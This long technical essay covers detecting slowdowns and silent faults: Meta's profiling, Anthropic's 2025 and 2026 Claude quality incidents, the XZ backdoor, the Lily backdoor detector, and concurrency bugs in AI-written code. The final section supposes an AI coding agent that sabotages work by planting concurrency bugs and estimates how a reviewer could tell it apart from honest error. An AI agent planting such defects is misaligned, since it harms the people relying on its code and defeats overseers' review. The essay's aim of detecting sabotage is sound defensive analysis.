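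*What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* compares instruction counts with elapsed time, and the two can lead to different conclusions. A program that waits a second for a lock, a disk or a network reply executes almost no extra instructions. A team that only counts instructions would miss such slowdowns, whatever their size. Adding a short timing test would catch the large ones.

Measuring individual functions also works for services that run on few servers. Invoicer, a Meta service that produces bills, runs on only 16. FBDetect takes a stack trace from each server every second instead of every minute, which gives about 1.4 million traces a day. With two weeks of earlier data for comparison, it can detect when a function's processor time increases by 0.5% of the service's total. In a test on a Python program, taking one trace per second reduced throughput by about 0.8%.

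A team can use ServiceLab's checks too. Comparing a version with itself shows how often the benchmark gives false alarms, and adding a known slowdown shows whether the benchmark can detect one of that size. Running the two versions alternately on the same machine keeps a gradual change in the machine's speed from affecting only one of them. A small project can also run change-point detection on its benchmark history. *Detection of Performance Changes in MooBench Results Using Nyrkiö on GitHub Actions* (2025) applies it to a benchmark run on GitHub's testing service.

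Small slowdowns that escape these tests can add up. A hundred changes that each slow a program by 0.048%, the median on FrontFaaS, make it about 5% slower. An overnight test with 1% noise would miss each one, but a handful of runs against a version from before the first change would reveal the total. Teams that only compare each version with the previous one never make this comparison. Improvements in the same period can hide the slowdowns, and the comparison doesn't identify a culprit, but an unexplained 5% loss is a reason to look more closely at the changes in between.

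The size of a team's own fleet is a poor guide to which slowdowns matter in software that other people run. A small team may maintain a library that millions of machines use, and a slowdown too small to matter on the team's own servers can be expensive in total. A slowdown can also be a sign of planted code, because that code takes time to run. Slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor this way in 2024.

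## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: an accident that users suspected was deliberate

Meta's engineers can look for a slowdown of 0.005% partly because computers measure processor time well. The quality of a language model's answers is harder to measure, and a fault can make some answers worse without causing an error message or a delay. Faults of this kind affected Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in August and September 2025. Some users suspected the company of lowering quality on purpose to save money. The company denied this, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

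| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 16 September (fix began on 4 September) | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Nonsensical words appeared in answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| The same | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| The most likely next word disappeared | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
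| The same | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (to 12 September for Opus 3) | Not published |

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens, meaning it could take into account a million words or pieces of words at once. From 5 August, Anthropic's routing system sent some ordinary, short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. The company did not explain why they were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread requests among servers sent many more short requests to the million-token servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later.

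About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A much smaller share of misrouted messages can produce that figure. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, a user has a 30% chance of at least one after about 45 messages, which isn't many for a coding agent. But a server that had answered one message usually received the follow-ups too, so the errors were clustered, and one user could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

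Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began releasing the corrected routing on 4 September, finished on its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and gave 18 September as the date for Amazon's. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists 4 September as the end of the problem, although the repair only began that day.

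### Corrupted output and a missing word

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. An optimization meant to speed up the model then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. An English answer could contain a Thai greeting, or a program an obvious syntax error. The software developer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said the fault lasted 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1. Anthropic undid the change and added a pre-release test for unexpected characters.

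The third fault had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16 binary digits, but the compiler made some steps run with 32.
3. In late August 2025, they released a rewrite that fixed the rounding, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
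4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. For some models and batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results.

Rounding can remove the most probable token. Suppose that token's probability is 0.3012, which rounds to 0.3008 in the 16-bit format. One step finds the highest probability at full precision, 0.3012, and the next keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high. If the second step uses the rounded value, it drops the token because 0.3008 is less than 0.3012.

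The bug in approximate top-k appeared only under certain conditions unrelated to the prompt, including which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Other users' requests presumably mattered too, because a server processes requests together in batches. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too. They then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the most likely tokens. Removing the workaround had exposed a hidden fault, much as the "Speed up tests" edit did in a Java project.

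### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from the usual mix of feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. By then all three faults were active and caused different symptoms on different models and hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google (TPUs), and two of the faults affected only its own TPU servers, so the reports contradicted one another.

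The company's evaluations did not show what users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. Suppose Sonnet 4 solves 70% of coding tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. By the formula for noisy benchmarks, a tester would need about five million tasks both before and after the change to detect that reliably. In the worst hour, the score would fall by 1.6 points, which would take about 13,000 tasks both before and after to detect. But a tester who compared the two kinds of server directly would need only about 330 tasks on each to find the ten-point difference.

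Nobody had a reason to make that comparison before suspecting the routing. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making the bad answers harder to find and reproduce.

Monitoring tools are better at detecting faults that stop an answer from arriving. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents it studied in Microsoft's language-model services. About 60% of these incidents were failures of the software that runs the models, and about 40% of those failures were timeouts, which a program can recognise without judging an answer.

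### Changes in testing

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. Similarly, ServiceLab inserts a known slowdown to check whether a test detects it. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, since a test that bypasses the normal routing can't reveal a routing error. It also planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

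OpenAI's engineers did something similar that autumn, after complaints about their coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how they linked user reports to the exact hardware that had produced the answers and evaluated each hardware type separately. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, so the engineers removed them. They also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. They found no single large cause, so the complaints may have had several small ones, including longer conversations and more complicated setups.

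### What outsiders could know about intent

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting Claude's performance. Others thought it might be using quantized models, which store their numbers with fewer digits and are cheaper to run but can be less accurate. Some blamed the users, saying their conversations or programs may have grown too long.

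Users had some reason for suspicion. A provider saves money by substituting a cheaper model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why customers, who see only the answers, would struggle to prove it. Claude's answers had become worse, and the company took about a month to confirm it. Two of the faults involved code meant to make the models run faster. The wish for efficiency did contribute to the problem, but trying to save computing power without losing quality is different from secretly accepting the loss.

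Earlier complaints also gave people reason to doubt that anything had changed. In 2023, users had accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and similar complaints about Claude had circulated in August 2024. Willison notes that such complaints often prove unfounded. That record makes it easier to dismiss a real fault, as a history of flaky tests does.

The details that Anthropic published suggest an accident. Adding stray Thai words to answers saves no money, and sending short requests to servers built for very long ones is an unlikely way to cut costs. One of the affected models, Haiku 3.5, was already among the cheaper ones. For the compiler fault, Anthropic showed code from December 2024 and from 11 August, before the faulty release, and a message to the engineers who had developed the approximate method. Those engineers could have contradicted a false story. Such faults are common in other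 software for running language models. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reported problems in two open-source systems, vLLM and SGLang, in which answers became wrong or worse without any error message. Numerical precision accounted for about a fifth of the causes.

Anthropic's denial is weaker evidence. It wrote that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load", but a company that did would probably deny it too. For the routing error, which had the largest published share, outsiders had only the company's own figures. An accident is still much more likely, because a company trying to save money would be unlikely to do it through three unrelated bugs with odd symptoms.

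### What would have settled it

An outsider could have tested one version of the accusation, that Anthropic was lowering quality to save capacity at peak times, by sending the same prompts at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. If the accusation were true, the answers should have been worse at busy hours. This test would have missed a permanent switch to a cheaper model.

Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and track the probabilities that the provider returns with it. They could detect a single step of additional training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For providers that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a small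 change in the model alters which one appears. The paper reports tests on 131 services from 34 providers.

Neither method is well suited to a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, since 100 identical prompts would reach a wrong server less than once on average. Both methods also detect a change without identifying its cause, so a rounding bug and a secret switch to a quantized model could look alike.

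A stricter test compares a service's answers with those of the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that works even when a substitute model handles only part of the traffic, but it needs a public copy of the genuine model, and Claude has none. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. This could have ruled out a substitute model, but the genuine model could still have run with a compiler bug. An independent auditor would have needed Anthropic's code history, internal messages and cost targets to determine whether the degradation was deliberate.

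### A deliberate change among the bugs in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users accused Anthropic again, and this time one of the causes was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results. It reversed the change on 7 April.
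- On 26 March, it released code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it instructed Claude to write shorter messages. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

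Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models themselves, but the company had knowingly made Claude Code reason less by default. It had told users about this in a message inside the program, an important difference from a secret downgrade. A user asking whether the decline was deliberate would still have needed three separate answers.

The outside evidence was mixed. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who argued that Claude had been reasoning less since February. Anthropic replied that one change she cited only hid the reasoning, though it acknowledged the lower default. Another widely shared claim was that Claude's accuracy on a benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the first test used six tasks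 and the second used 30, and on the six they shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

The suspected motive was also plausible. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation that Anthropic was moving computing power to Mythos, its newer model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the company's statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure. On 26 March, the day Anthropic released the faulty deletion code, it also announced that users would reach their limits sooner at peak hours. The bug used up those limits faster too, so users could easily attribute that symptom to the announced change.

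On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed that bug, one of its engineers said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about lower quality. The engineer also denied that Anthropic degraded its models to manage demand. That denial could have been true even if the product had become worse. The full account appeared on 23 April.

Independent monitoring would have had trouble detecting the last of the three changes, an instruction that was in place for four days. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker, inspired by the 2025 incident, that tests Claude Code on programming tasks every day. If such a tracker ran 50 tasks a day and Claude normally solved 70%, it would need about 73 days of results before a three-point drop and another 73 after it to detect the drop reliably.

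The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then masked the bug while engineers were trying to reproduce it. After finding the cause, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty change and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug in a change already known to be faulty, and Anthropic did not report how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless changes.

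## The XZ backdoor: planted code exposed by slow logins

Engineers mistook the effects of the XZ backdoor for an ordinary bug, whereas users suspected that the faults in Claude were deliberate when they probably weren't. XZ Utils is a widely used set of compression programs for Linux and similar systems. In February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor in its library, liblzma, that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it about five weeks later, when it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he was led to it by logins that used a lot of processor time and by errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory.

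### From a noisy benchmark to a backdoor

Freund found the backdoor by accident. In an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), he said he was measuring whether a colleague's change slowed PostgreSQL down. The difference was only 1 to 2%, and repeated runs varied more than he liked, so he checked whether another program was using the processor. He occasionally saw sshd, the OpenSSH program that handles remote logins, using a surprising share of it.

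The machine was on the public internet, where automated attackers constantly guess at usernames. Rejecting them should take almost no processor time. Freund wrote the same day on LWN, a Linux news site, that he had noticed nothing while logging in and had only been trying to reduce background activity on the machine (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). Many retellings wrongly say he noticed that his own login was slow.

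He then profiled sshd and found that it spent much of its time in liblzma code that the profiler couldn't match to any named function. This made no sense, because rejecting a login requires no compression. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH in a way that loads the library indirectly.

The library also seemed familiar to Freund. About a month earlier, after some package updates, Valgrind had reported invalid memory writes in his automated PostgreSQL tests. He had failed to find the cause before a trip and silenced the warning. He found his old commands in the terminal history and saw that both problems involved liblzma. After a few hours he was sure that something was wrong, and after a few days he could report it. He first blamed the profiler, then Debian's packaging, and finally XZ itself.

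His message gives these timings.

| What Freund timed | Normal | With the backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected login | 0.299 s | 0.807 s |
| Starting sshd, on an older machine | about 0.01 s | about 0.5 s |

The backdoor therefore added about half a second. The client used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both login tests, so the extra work was all on the server. The slow step ran when sshd started, but it delayed every login because recent versions of OpenSSH run sshd again for each connection (Johnston, 2024).

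### Luck and method

Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". In other years he had spent this part of PostgreSQL's release cycle reviewing code instead of measuring performance. His test server had slow processor cores and its turbo mode was off, so the delay was longer than it would have been on his laptop. He had also switched off password logins; otherwise, he said, he could have attributed the processor time to the encryption involved in checking passwords.

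The timing was lucky too. The next XZ release, 5.6.1, no longer caused the Valgrind errors, and Freund doubts he would have found the backdoor if he had already been using that version. Debian adopted it on 27 March, the day before he reported the problem.

If Andres Freund had accepted a noisy benchmark, he would have had no reason to look at the list of running programs. He knew roughly how much CPU time a rejected login should use, so he noticed that these were using too much. He then used a profiler to narrow the problem from the whole server to one library. The Valgrind errors appeared in his tests partly because he routinely compiled PostgreSQL with an option that makes profiling easier. Another engineer with the same habits could have found the backdoor, though probably not on the same day.

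LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* accepts both popular readings of the case, that the community's diligence worked and that incredible luck saved it. Freund stopped investigating and started again a couple of times. He doubts that the backdoor would have stayed hidden for years, but he thinks that if a later version had slowed logins by only a few milliseconds, people would most likely have found it by investigating an actual break-in.

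### Valgrind errors with a plausible explanation

Fedora's developers had a good chance to find the backdoor more than three weeks earlier. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests of Performance Co-Pilot, a monitoring toolkit, had started to fail over the weekend. The failing tests ran programs under Valgrind, which now reported writes to memory that the programs should not have touched.

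Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora's XZ package, first ran some of XZ's own tests and saw no error. By that afternoon he could reproduce the problem with a program that only loaded the library, so the fault was consistent under Valgrind. Within two hours he found that switching off one build option removed the errors. In an email to other Fedora developers, Jones (2024) called this a temporary fix, said that "we're still not quite sure what is going on here", and asked for better diagnostic output. Fedora's *xz-5.6.0-3.fc41* (2024), the update containing the workaround, passed its automated checks, and the next day Scott confirmed that his tests were working again.

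An innocent explanation was easy to believe. The build option controls how a program chooses the fastest version of a function for its processor, and XZ had only just started to use this feature. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a genuine bug involving the feature crashed programs on the Gentoo distribution and apparently had nothing to do with the backdoor. Mark Wielaard pointed out in the discussion of Scott's report that Valgrind also has a known problem with the feature.

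Jones kept the report open because the errors had been worked around but not fixed. He closed it on 9 March, when XZ 5.6.1 came out with a change that Jia Tan had described as the fix for the Valgrind errors. The *Timeline* calls that change "a misdirection, but an effective one". The errors stopped because Jia Tan had also replaced the backdoor with a version that didn't cause them. Wielaard read Jia Tan's description after the backdoor was discovered, found it somewhat plausible, and doubted that he would have been suspicious at the time.

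The errors were then used to argue for installing the new version. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* quotes comments from suspicious accounts with little earlier activity, including one that wanted 5.6.1 because the extra Valgrind output was making tests fail.

Looking back after the discovery, Jones (2024) thinks the build option had disabled the backdoor as well as stopping the errors. Fedora 40 kept this workaround only because it was already in its beta freeze, while the development version moved to 5.6.1 and dropped it. He also thinks days of inspecting the release would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

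Treating the errors as a bug was reasonable at first, since memory errors after a library update are nearly always honest mistakes. Fedora's developers told Jia Tan about the errors, as they would tell any maintainer. The investigation was weak because it ended with them accepting an explanation from the person who had planted the code. They could have asked someone outside the project to explain the bad writes before Jones closed the report. Freund already suspected Jia Tan, who was XZ's security contact, so he reported the backdoor to Debian and to a private list for Linux distributions instead.

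### Would a timing test have caught it?

The XZ attacker did not intend to slow anything down. The delay was a side effect of the backdoor, and it was large, making a rejected login take 2.7 times as long. Meta looks for slowdowns thousands of times smaller. The case therefore gives little support to the common conclusion that performance monitoring catches sabotage.

Freund thinks he would not have noticed a delay of a few hundred microseconds. An automated comparison could have done better, as the formula for noisy benchmarks shows. The table gives the number of runs needed with each version of the library, old and new, for an 80% chance of detecting a delay, assuming that each timing varies by 5%.

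| Added delay | Runs timing a 0.3 s login | Runs timing a 0.01 s start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | 1 |
| 5 ms | about 140 | 1 |
| 0.3 ms | about 39,000 | about 44 |

Timing only the start-up makes the same delay a much larger share of the measurement, similar to how FBDetect measures single functions. Forty-four normal start-ups take less than half a second, so a test could have collected enough samples quickly. But a Linux distribution would have needed such a test for sshd and would have had to run it after updating a compression library.

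The test would also have had to start sshd as a real server does. When Freund first started it by hand, the delay disappeared, which made him more suspicious. Such differences between manual and normal runs are worth investigating, though most have harmless causes.

A timing test can detect a backdoor like the one in XZ because the extra code takes time to run. The same test could miss a planted race, which may be just a missing lock and so usually makes a program slightly faster. The XZ case is also a poor guide to how many backdoors a timing test would catch. We know about this one because it was slow, and a faster one might still be undiscovered.

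### Checks on releases and builds

LWN asks why projects publish release archives containing material missing from their public repositories, and why distributions build from those archives. Part of the XZ backdoor was only in the archive, so comparing the archive with the repository would have shown a difference. But legitimate releases also contain added files, so a reviewer would have had to inspect those files. Freund suspects that nobody would have noticed if the attacker had put everything in the repository, where this comparison would find nothing.

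LWN also mentions reproducible builds, in which independent builders compile the same source and check that they get identical programs. This exposes tampering on one builder's machine. But if all the builders had started from the XZ release archive, they would have produced identical copies of the backdoor.

Fuzzing, another routine check, runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. XZ used OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, but Jia Tan, whose code needed checking, could change how the check worked. Jia Tan redirected the service's reports in 2023 and later changed the fuzzed version to switch off the feature that the backdoor would use. The *Timeline* notes that the second change may have been innocuous by itself.

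### Lily: looking for backdoors in each change

Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a backdoor can work without causing one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing to look for backdoors in new code. Lily records a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program.

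1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing and records which combinations of system calls are normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and looks for inputs that produce any other combination.
3. It runs each of those inputs on the old version. If the old version doesn't produce the same combination, Lily reports a possible backdoor.
4. It lists the changed lines that the input reached and those that led to the unusual calls.

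In 2011, attackers put a backdoor into a release of the file-transfer program vsFTPd. Entering a certain username opened remote access to any server running that release. The release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed these to seven.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, with 20 runs for each change. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks and ten were synthetic.

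| | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| False alarms on harmless code | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Lily detected every backdoor at least once in 20 runs, but some were much harder to detect. In releases of libpng, an image library, it succeeded in only 31 of 80 runs. At that rate, by the formula for reruns, seven runs, or 70 minutes, are needed for a 95% chance of detection. More runs would not remove most of the false alarms on releases, because 40 of the 43 came from two releases of one sound library, which Lily flagged every time.

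A project with 100 changes a day would get a false alarm about every five days. Since real backdoors are extremely rare, nearly all alarms would be false, though each report is short enough to check quickly. Lily keeps the false alarm rate this low by flagging only behaviour that is both abnormal and new. With just one of these conditions, it raised false alarms on 10 to 14% of single changes.

ROSA, the same group's earlier tool, compares a short fuzzing run with a long one on a single version of a program. It often takes hours and usually raises several false alarms, but unlike Lily, it can find backdoors that are already present. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest auditing a project with ROSA first. They also suggest that code-hosting platforms run Lily, which would keep a dishonest maintainer from switching it off.

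XZ was not among the 13 programs, and Lily might well have missed its backdoor. Only someone with the attacker's private key could use it, and a fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing a valid key. Lily also can't analyze code the fuzzer never reaches. Across 337 code changes, fuzzing covered an average of only about 32% of the reachable changed lines, mostly because the projects' fuzzing setups were incomplete.

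An attacker might also tamper with the saved inputs that define normal behaviour. When the researchers added 100 misleading inputs, detection fell to 54% for single changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode removed those inputs and restored the original rates, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% and 18%.

Lily is designed to detect code that gives someone hidden access. A missing lock, a slow loop or a memory leak may produce only system calls that the program already makes, in which case Lily would report nothing.

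## Telling a planted defect from an accident: kernel patches and coding agents

Once Freund found the XZ backdoor, it was clearly deliberate, because programmers don't accidentally write code that gives a stranger control of a server. A missing lock is harder to judge because programmers also forget locks by accident. To estimate how likely sabotage is, a reviewer needs to know how often honest programmers and AI agents make the same mistake, and how often reviewers catch it.

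### How often kernel reviewers catch timing bugs

Anyone can email a patch, a proposed code change, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, a 2020 paper by Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota, examined whether someone could deliberately get a harmful patch past the kernel's reviewers. It concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In concurrent code, one thread may release the memory while another is still using it, so the failure depends on timing.

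The study's best-known numbers come from bugs that people introduced presumably by accident, rather than from planted ones. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from patches that other people had written between January 2015 and August 2020. Reviewers caught some of these bugs before the patch entered the kernel, and somebody found the others afterwards. The catch rate is the share that reviewers caught.

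The catch rate was 19.4% when concurrency was involved, the lowest of any factor studied. It was between 36% and 42% for three other complications, and 56.6% for the baseline group. Concurrency bugs also tended to stay in the kernel longest.

Wu and Lu call these rates upper bounds, because some bugs that reviewers missed are still undiscovered. If reviewers caught 20 bugs and people later found 80 more, the catch rate appears to be 20%, but if another 50 are still hidden, it is actually 13%. This argument assumes that the researchers found every bug the reviewers caught. A reviewer who notices a mistake may just ask for a new version, and researchers searching old emails could easily miss that. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 19.4%.

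The table that gives the 19.4% rate doesn't show the number of cases. If it was 6 out of 31, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 36%.

The rate at which reviewers catch accidental bugs may also not apply well to sabotage. A saboteur can choose a bug that reviewers are likely to miss, which would lower the rate. But reviewers may read a stranger's patch more closely than patches from developers they know and trust, who introduce many of the accidental bugs.

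### Three patches and a withdrawal

Wu and Lu also tested reviewers directly, with only three patches. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they say they waited until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then pointed out the bug and supplied a correct patch. None of the three faulty patches entered the kernel. This test is too small to add much to the rates from accidental bugs. Even if reviewers had approved all three patches, the result would be compatible with a catch rate as high as 63%, because at that rate reviewers would still miss three bugs in a row 5% of the time.

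The kernel's reviewers had not agreed to take part. The researchers had assumed that studying a review process was not research on people, so they got an exemption from their university's ethics board only afterwards. They had told kernel developers in general terms that a malicious contributor could introduce bugs, and the developers replied that they already knew patches could do so "unintentionally or intentionally".

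Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper from a leading security conference on 26 April 2021. In their letter, they admitted that they had studied the kernel community without proper consent and wasted its effort, and said they didn't want the study to become a model for others. They withdrew the paper over the experiment's method and did not retract the catch rates, but rates from a withdrawn paper deserve more caution than ordinary published results.

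Repeated sabotage is risky even when the catch rate is low. If reviewers independently catch 19.4% of such bugs, someone who submits ten will get about eight through, but has an 88% chance of having at least one caught. Catching one matters more if reviewers can then find the other nine patches, which is difficult when the author used a different name for each.

### The kernel's rule on "theoretical" races

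According to Wu and Lu, one reason weaknesses stay in the kernel is a rule against patches for "theoretical race condition" issues. The rule's current wording, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, excludes such patches "unless an explanation of how the bug can be exploited is also provided".

The rule covers only the stable releases, which receive fixes after publication and run on most people's machines. A fix must be in the main version of the kernel before it can enter a stable release. Developers can fix a suspected race in the main version, but the fix won't reach existing stable releases without an explanation of how the race could do harm. A fix for a slowdown must address a notable problem that a user has reported, and only someone who maintains a distribution's kernel should submit it.

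Under the kernel's stricter guidance on security reports, an issue that nobody can reproduce counts as not exploitable and so not a security bug, and reporters should state any timing conditions (Linux kernel documentation). *The Linux Kernel threat model* also excludes probabilistic attacks that work only under laboratory conditions with no background activity.

These rules have a practical purpose. Wu and Lu report that kernel developers receive more than 400 bug reports by email on an average day, and every repair can introduce a new fault. But the definition counts a bug as harmless if nobody can reproduce it. GE's engineers needed eight weeks to reproduce the race in XA/21, even though it had already shut down FirstEnergy's alarms. Under this definition, a rare race gets attention only after somebody has made it fail on demand, for example with inserted delays or controlled scheduling.

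### Concurrency bugs that AI models write by accident

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, tested how often AI models make mistakes in concurrent code. They took 43 problems from a concurrent programming textbook, added 72 reworded variants, and asked 23 models to solve each one in Java. They checked the programs with Java PathFinder, which systematically explores the possible thread orders within limits on time and depth.

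GPT-5 did best, with 77.4% of its programs correct at the first attempt. Six of its 115 programs had a race and two had a deadlock, or 7% in total. Claude Opus 4.1 had seven with races and five with deadlocks, or 10%. Weaker models sometimes had fewer races, but only because much of their code didn't compile. The paper's totals for all 23 models don't match the sums of its rows, so the numbers for individual models are safer to use.

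Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the programs that passed the model checker and judged 106 of them correct. Two of the other nine failed to stop their threads properly, which could become a leak in a long-running service.

The 7% rate is higher than we should expect in ordinary work, because every problem in this benchmark requires several threads. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) covered a wider range of programming in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*. They gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks and examined the results with SonarQube, a program that searches code for about 550 kinds of problem without running it. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of bugs.

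| Model | All bugs | Concurrency | Leaks and resource handling | Performance | Concurrency bugs per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 423 | 41 | 63 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 352 | 5 | 29 | 22 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 406 | 7 | 30 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 398 | 5 | 51 | 11 | 1.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 247 | 7 | 24 | 13 | 1.6 |

Concurrency accounted for 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's bugs but for less than 3% of any other model's. Sonnet 4 also wrote the most code, about 371,000 lines compared with 288,000 for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it still had about six times as many concurrency bugs per line as 3.7 Sonnet. It may have used threads more often, which the study did not measure.

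All three authors work for Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, and they conclude that AI-written code needs this kind of analysis. SonarQube can also flag correct code and miss bugs that don't match its rules. All five models are old, and newer ones may have quite different rates. Even so, the comparison shows that the rate of accidental concurrency bugs can rise eightfold between two models from the same company. A team that measured the older model and then switched could easily mistake the new model's accidental bugs for sabotage.

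### What five bugs in 100 changes prove

Suppose honest agents introduce a concurrency bug in 0.5% of their changes (within the range in the table) and a saboteur does so in 5%. Before looking at any code, a reviewer thinks one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur. The reviewer then finds five such bugs in 100 changes by one agent.

Bayes' rule gives the new odds of sabotage. Each bug is ten times as likely from a saboteur as from an honest agent, so it multiplies the odds by 10. Each clean change is slightly less likely from a saboteur (95% compared with 99.5%), so it multiplies the odds by about 0.955. Five bugs and 95 clean changes together give

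(0.05 / 0.005)⁵ × (0.95 / 0.995)⁹⁵ ≈ 1,230

The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 1.23 to 1, which is a probability of 55%.

Counting agents gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents are saboteurs. About 18 of them would have exactly five bugs in 100 changes, as would about 15 of the 99,900 honest agents, through bad luck. An agent with exactly five bugs is therefore slightly more likely to be a saboteur than to be honest.

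| Bugs found in 100 changes | Odds of sabotage multiplied by | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 118 | 11% |
| 5 | 1,230 | 55% |
| 6 | 12,900 | 93% |

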